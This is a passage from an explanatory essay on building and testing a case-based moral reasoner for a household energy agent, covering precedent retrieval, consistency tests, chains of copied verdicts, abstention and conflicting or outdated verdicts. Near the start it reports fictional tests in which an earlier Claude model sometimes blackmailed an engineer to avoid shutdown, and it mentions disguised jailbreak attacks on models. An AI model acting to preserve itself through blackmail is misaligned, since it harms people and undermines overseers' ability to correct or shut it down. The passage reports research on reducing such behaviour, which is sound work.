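Jin and colleagues then trained two of the models with a method called CADA, in which the model reasons about harmful requests using short rules and cases. Its reward is 1 for refusing with some reasoning, 0 for refusing without any and −1 for complying, and a penalty keeps its behaviour close to the original. After training, disguised attacks on LLaMA-3-8B succeeded 20.4% of the time, down from 44.4%, and the model answered 89.1% of safe requests, up from 88.0%. Attacks on Deepthought-8B still succeeded 76.2% of the time, down from 84.0%, and it answered 91.2% of safe requests, up from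 88.8%.

These are useful gains from only 500 training requests, but the reward doesn't measure whether the model's reasoning uses the cases. The results show that the whole procedure works to some extent, but not that the models learned to compare a new request with a precedent.

### What carries over from training cases

A model trained on cases no longer looks up a precedent, so its developers need to know how well the training carries over to new cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An earlier Claude model had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests offered the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and Claude Sonnet 4 took it 22% of the time.

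The team first trained the model on about 10,000 cases much like the tests, all showing the AI behaving well. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. When the responses in the training cases also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits, which covered other kinds of situations.

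The team then tried a different kind of case, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These cases were much less like the tests, because the AI had no decision of its own to make. They still brought the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data, and the model trained on them also did better on an audit of its general behaviour.

We would expect the opposite of a nearest-case reasoner, since the cases most like the test should help it most. One explanation is that a model trained on near-copies of a test can learn what to do in that kind of scene, while a model trained on advice has to learn considerations that also apply elsewhere. But the advice cases also differed in quality, because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than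 with no training, so most of the improvement came from the carefully reasoned answers rather than the dilemmas themselves.

This suggests that recording good reasons for the verdict on 500 Wh would help the builder of an energy agent more than collecting hundreds of similar evenings labelled "ethical". But blackmail is plainly wrong, and a model can avoid it without weighing amounts. To learn that 550 Wh is acceptable on a given evening and 600 Wh is not, the model would have to apply its reasons to a quantity, which Kutasov and colleagues did not test.

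## Testing the reasoner and maintaining its cases

Once a builder has chosen the records, the distance function and the adaptation rules, the easiest way to test the agent is with its own case base. The builder can use leave-one-out cross-validation again, this time to measure how often the agent correctly predicts a hidden verdict. If the builder has already used this method to choose the feature weights, the test needs cases that played no part in that choice.

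An agent may score well without judging well. If nine in ten stored verdicts are "ethical", an agent that always answers "ethical" scores 90%. Storing the agent's own verdicts also inflates the score. Suppose a person judged 500 Wh ethical and the agent copied that verdict to 600, 700, 800, 900 and 1,000 Wh. If the builder hides any one of these six cases, the agent can copy the same answer from a neighbouring case, so it scores 100%. The builder should therefore test the agent only on cases that people judged and, when hiding one, also hide every case whose verdict was copied from it.

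The individual failures are more informative than the score. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) describes the "reachability set" of a case, which contains all the cases that would give it the right verdict. If the set is empty, a person has to decide whether the stored verdict is a mistake or the case is an exception that nothing else resembles, such as a household with a sick child during a shortage.

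### Changing one thing at a time

To see how the agent behaves between its stored cases, the builder can use a single evening as the test case, raise its consumption from 400 to 700 Wh in steps of 10 Wh, and note where the verdict changes. If the limit is 550 Wh and the agent copies the verdict of the nearer of two stored cases, 500 Wh (ethical) and 700 Wh (unethical), the verdict changes at about 600 Wh, which residents can see is too high.

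Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran a similar test on nine language models in three simulated jobs. In one job, the model decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises over five levels from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Apart from a correction for chance, their measure of consistency is

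M = (change from the first level to the last) / (total movement between levels).

If a model recommends the upgrade 90%, 70%, 40%, 10% and 30% of the time, the rate moves by 100 percentage points in total but ends 60 points from where it started, so M is 0.6. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending the upgrade 96% of the time to 2%. GPT-5.4 recommended it least at the fourth level and then more often at the fifth, where the price was highest.

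A model that never changes its verdict also gets an M of 1, so an energy agent that approved every amount would pass. A good agent could fail, because the right verdict can change twice as consumption rises. If a frail person needs 450 Wh and the fair share is 550 Wh, the right verdict goes from "unethical" to "ethical" and back to "unethical". The measure works better for a quantity whose increase is always morally better or always morally worse, such as the excess over the fair share.

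The number of flips is also hard to interpret by itself. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports it alongside the "boundary mass", the share of scenarios in which the model's original preference was close to 50–50. If that share is high, frequent flips may show only that the model was undecided to begin with.

If switching from watt-hours to kilowatt-hours reverses any verdict, the agent has a fault. Changing a weight may reverse a verdict, because weights express moral priorities. The builder can vary each weight within the range that residents find reasonable and count the reversals. A verdict that reverses within that range, as it did between cases A and B, depends on a choice of weight that nobody has justified.

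Rewording a scenario is the equivalent, for a language model, of changing units. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts and numbers, and ran each version 100 times at each level. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model chose an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one part of the test. The largest shift was 99 points. Newer models may be steadier, but a builder can only check this by testing more than one wording.

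### Pairs that differ in one moral respect

Experts can also write pairs of similar cases that deserve opposite verdicts, such as using 600 Wh to heat a sick child's room and using 600 Wh to heat an empty one. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did this for ten datasets of language tasks. They made small changes to test items, and most of these changes altered the right answer. They counted a model as consistent on a set of related items only if it got every item right. Models did significantly worse than on the original tests, by up to 25%. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 items.

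An agent that copies the nearest verdict will often retrieve the same case for both members of a pair. It then gets exactly one of them right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50% and its consistency is zero. Accuracy limits how consistent an agent can be, and *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) recommends judging consistency against what is achievable at a given accuracy. An agent with 80% accuracy on 20 pairs makes 8 mistakes. Its consistency is 60% if the mistakes fall in 8 different pairs and 80% if they fill 4 pairs.

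An agent might also react to any edit, moral or not. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) controls for this. Its rating set has 89 pairs that differ morally, 96 that concern other norms and 40 that are purely descriptive. The researchers matched the norm pairs to the moral pairs in the size and position of the edit. They wrote all the pairs before running any pretrained model on them, so they could not tailor them to a model's weaknesses. A builder could likewise check that repainting the child's room does not change the verdict.

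A small change in wording can reverse people's moral judgment but barely affect a language model's. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people gave an average moral rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. The rating fell to −0.32 when "things for themselves" became "food for their children". GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the two versions 3.70 and 3.81.

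Gardner and colleagues point out that tests of this kind can reveal a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can label every case near a given one.

### Finding the faulty step

When a verdict is wrong, the builder needs to know whether the agent chose the wrong precedent or adapted the right one badly. To find out, the builder can have an expert choose the precedent and let the agent adapt it. If the verdict is now right, the error was in retrieval. If it is still wrong, the builder should check whether the adaptation rules are faulty or the record leaves out something important.

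The two kinds of error can cancel out. Suppose a household wants 600 Wh for heating on an evening with a limit of 550 Wh, and an informed judge would score this 0.2. The agent retrieves a case in which 580 Wh for a swimming pool scored 0.1, subtracts 0.02 for the extra 20 Wh and gets 0.08, so it correctly refuses. The expert replaces this precedent with one in which 400 Wh for heating scored 0.8. The agent subtracts 0.2 for the extra 200 Wh and gets 0.6, so it wrongly approves. A builder who looked only at final verdicts would conclude that the better precedent had made the agent worse.

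### The chain of copied verdicts

An agent that stores copied verdicts can drift from approving 500 Wh to approving 1,000 Wh in small steps. If it accepts any precedent within 100 Wh, it can approve 500 + 100k Wh after k steps, up to the heater's maximum. A stored refusal at 1,000 Wh does little to prevent this. If the household raises its request by 10 Wh at a time, the nearest case is the latest approval until the agent has approved 980 Wh.

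The order of requests can also determine the verdicts. Leake and Whitehead's *Case Provenance* describes a system that decides on a $20,000 loan by copying the decision for the applicant with the closest income. It starts with a refusal at $40,000 and an approval at $125,000. If applicants earning $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 then apply in that order, it refuses all three, because each is closest to the previous refusal. In the reverse order, it approves the applicants earning $100,000 and $80,000, and the one earning $60,000 is equally close to an approval and a refusal.

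This system is not what logicians call cautiously monotonic. A reasoner has this property if adding its own conclusions to what it knows never changes its other conclusions. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) traces the idea to Dov Gabbay, who proposed it in 1984 as a test of whether a system really reasons. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) applies it to reasoners that learn from cases. A builder can easily test for it by storing a batch of the agent's own verdicts and checking whether any other verdict changes.

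The chain has the form of the sorites paradox. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) introduces the paradox with the question of how many grains of wheat make a heap, since no single grain seems to make the difference. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (2026) uses snapshots of a man losing his hair, in which no observer sees him become bald between one moment and the next. In the energy version, the first premise is that 500 Wh is ethical. The second, which the agent's copying rule implements, is that another 100 Wh never changes the verdict. Together they imply that every amount is ethical.

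*Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015) distinguishes two tasks that people confuse when they think about the paradox: judging whether two things are the same or different, and putting each thing in a class. In the first task, a person can find 500 Wh the same as 600 Wh, and 600 Wh the same as 700 Wh, but 500 Wh different from 700 Wh, without contradiction. In the second, if 500 Wh is ethical and 1,000 Wh is not, the class has to change somewhere in between. Applying a retrieval threshold is a task of the first kind, and giving a verdict is one of the second. The chain starts when the agent treats "similar" as if it meant "in the same class".

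The paper also allows the response to be a probability, which can change a little at every step. A score that falls gradually with consumption works similarly, and suits a harm that grows gradually, such as a neighbour's flat getting colder. If a cable fails at 550 Wh, no paradox arises, because the premise that another 100 Wh never matters is false.

### Breaking the chain

An adaptation rule makes the chain less dangerous. If each step of 100 Wh subtracts 0.1, the agent reaches the same score for 1,000 Wh in five steps as in one. But the chain still lets the agent apply the rule across a gap of 500 Wh, which the retrieval threshold would otherwise have prevented. Errors also build up. When Leake and Whitehead gave a system 100 correct house prices and 1,000 new problems without feedback, the errors in the case base were larger the more adaptations lay behind the average stored case.

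The safest remedy is to store a verdict only after a person has judged the action anew. The agent may still use the 500 Wh case to decide on 600 Wh, but its own verdict never becomes a precedent. The case base then grows only as fast as people answer, and Leake and Whitehead mention a help desk where fewer than 8% of users gave feedback. Scoring the action by its results is quicker, but it lets in bad decisions that turned out well by luck.

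Another remedy is to record where each verdict came from. When someone corrects a case, the agent can then recalculate the cases derived from it, although this doesn't stop the chain. In Leake and Whitehead's tests, on house prices and the ages of shellfish, the best ways of spreading corrections reduced errors by 12% to 17%. The record also helps identify which cases to check. Correcting the case with the longest chain behind it left 75% to 82% less error than correcting cases at random. These are large gains for one extra field per case, but the tests used weak adaptation rules and problems with known answers. Recalculation also relies on the same rules, so it would repeat a mistake about the limit at 550 Wh.

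The builder can also have the agent measure distances only from cases that a person judged. With a threshold of 100 Wh, the agent can then use the original case to approve 600 Wh but never 700 Wh. This reduces coverage, because the agent can no longer extend its own earlier decisions to new cases and has to ask about 700 Wh. If the limit is 550 Wh, the agent still wrongly approves 600 Wh, because that is within the threshold of the original case.

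A fixed limit, such as 550 Wh per household, stops the chain at the point the builder chooses. But someone has to know what limit to set, and that limit may be wrong for a home with a sick child. It also covers only one feature. The agent could still gradually extend its approval of 500 Wh from freezing evenings to mild ones.

Measuring distance from the original cases and recording where each case came from is probably the best trade-off for most builders. Fixed limits are worth adding where the physical danger is known, as with a cable.

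### When to abstain

An agent that applies its precedents only to closely similar cases will often have no verdict, and then it should ask a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys programs that can decline to answer and distinguishes two reasons for declining. In novelty rejection, the new case is too unlike the program's earlier cases. In ambiguity rejection, the program can't determine which answer is right, for instance because similar cases have different answers. Adding cases may reduce novelty rejections, but it won't resolve ambiguity if the records lack the feature that explains why the answers differ. An energy agent should also ask when it has found a good precedent but has no adaptation rule that covers the difference. For example, it might have a rule for an extra 100 Wh but none for a neighbour's new oxygen machine.

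An agent that asks more often makes fewer errors but decides fewer cases. Chow's rule, from the early work on rejection, sets the balance by how bad a question is compared with a wrong verdict. If it is a tenth as bad, the agent should decide only when it is at least 90% sure. When cases A and B voted on 600 Wh, "ethical" won with 57%, so this agent would ask. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two alternatives that don't require the builder to say how bad an error is. The builder can fix the share of cases the agent must decide and minimise its errors, which is what residents who will tolerate only five questions a month need. Or the builder can fix the error rate and maximise the share of cases the agent decides.

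Suppose an agent faces 100 proposals and would get 20 wrong if it decided them all. Instead, it decides 70, of which it gets 66 right, and refers the other 30, of which it would have got 16 wrong. It is then right on 94% of the cases it decides, compared with 80% if it had decided them all, but 14 of its referrals were unnecessary. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend measuring both the accuracy of the accepted answers and how well the program identifies its own mistakes.

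*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which comes with a guarantee. In a version based on nearest neighbours, the agent tries each label on the new case and measures the distance to the nearest case with that label. It then works out what fraction of the cases with that label, counting the new one, are at least as isolated as the new case. If 2 of 40 are, the fraction is 0.05, and with a cut-off ε of 0.1 the agent discards the label. If one label remains, the agent gives that verdict. If neither remains, the case is novel, and if both remain, it is ambiguous.

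The guarantee is that the set of surviving labels omits the right one with probability ε. This is not the error rate of the verdicts the agent gives. An empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels never is, so the error rate for single labels is

(ε − share of empty sets) / (share of single labels).

With ε = 0.1, 2% empty sets and 40% single labels, the error rate among single labels is (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.40, or 20%, twice the 10% a builder might expect.

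Abstention can be very frequent. When Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour version on a dataset of 1,055 chemicals, starting with 100 examples, it gave a single label at most about 40% of the time. A better distance function or more cases might improve this, but an energy agent may well have fewer than 100 human verdicts.

The guarantee also assumes that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. An agent that stores its own verdicts violates this assumption, and so does a neighbourhood whose standards change. Abstention may be unfair, since households with unusual needs will wait for an answer more often. They should at least get a safe amount of heat while they wait.

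### When stored verdicts conflict

Even a case base of only human verdicts can contradict itself. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example with two trade secret cases. In both, the plaintiff had protected the secret, but anyone could have worked it out from the product. The plaintiff won the first case despite having disclosed the secret to outsiders. The defendant won the second despite having obtained the secret by deception. If a new case has all of these features, a fortiori reasoning forces a verdict for each side.

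One response is to accept only decisions that keep the case base consistent, a rule that *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out for courts. Like Canavotto's proposal, this rule favours whoever decides first.

Courts instead let some decisions outrank others. In *When Precedents Clash* (2024), Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo formalise the practice of common-law courts, using England and Wales as their example. A court first disregards decisions by courts that have no authority over it, then those that have since been overruled or were made in ignorance of a binding precedent. If the remaining decisions still conflict, the most recent one from the highest court prevails.

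A neighbourhood could do the same. Suppose a residents' meeting rules in March that 600 Wh is unethical when supplies are short. In July, one resident who hasn't seen that ruling approves 650 Wh in the same circumstances. The agent should ignore the July verdict. If the meeting itself approves 600 Wh in November, the new decision overrules the March one. The agent's own inferred verdicts should rank lowest, like the decisions of English county courts, which set no binding precedent.

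This requires recording little more than each case's date, who decided it and which precedents they saw. It determines whose verdict counts, but the latest decision of the highest body may still be wrong. The models also let the builder treat cases from the same day or week as simultaneous. Two conflicting verdicts from one meeting could then remain unresolved, and the agent would have to ask which to follow.

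### When verdicts go out of date

Engineers developed case-base maintenance partly because large case bases become slow. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues explain that each new case adds to search time but contributes less and less new knowledge. Deleting cases can leave a system unable to solve some problems, so Smyth and Keane proposed protecting "pivotal" cases, which solve problems that no other case can solve.

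Methods that suit engineering can be dangerous in ethics. One classic technique deletes cases that disagree with their neighbours, on the assumption that they are noise, but such a case may be a real exception, such as one involving a sick child. *Relevant Knowledge First* proposes deleting unused items instead of old ones. But a verdict about a neighbour's oxygen machine might go unused for years and still matter more than many verdicts about ordinary evenings.

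Age is also a poor guide to how much weight a case should have. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (2024) lists questions for challenging a precedent, such as whether a case is too old to be relevant and whether a recent one is established enough to have influence. If the agent gave every old verdict less weight, it would weaken the ban on cutting off a neighbour's heating along with outdated views about fair shares.

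Knowing whether the facts or the norms have changed helps identify which verdicts to review. If the grid switches from gas to solar power, an old objection to emissions may no longer apply, even though nobody's values have changed. An agent that recorded its reason for each verdict can find the affected ones and recalculate them. If residents instead lower the fair share from 550 Wh to 450 Wh, every verdict that relied on the old share needs review, including those that happen to agree with the new one.

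When the standard changes, the builder should mark the old verdicts as superseded, keep them for the record, and ask residents to judge fresh cases close to the new limit in each season. Adding new verdicts is not enough. Suppose the agent has 200 verdicts based on the old share, and the first ten based on the new one all concern January evenings. A nearest-case agent would apply the new standard in January and the old one in July, though nobody chose this.

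The change may happen without anyone announcing it, however. To detect it, the builder can repeat the first test in chronological order, predicting each recent verdict only from older ones. If the agent used to get nine in ten right and now gets six, something has shifted. The residents' values may have changed, or different residents may have started answering the questions. To tell which, the builder should ask some of the earlier judges to look at the same cases again.
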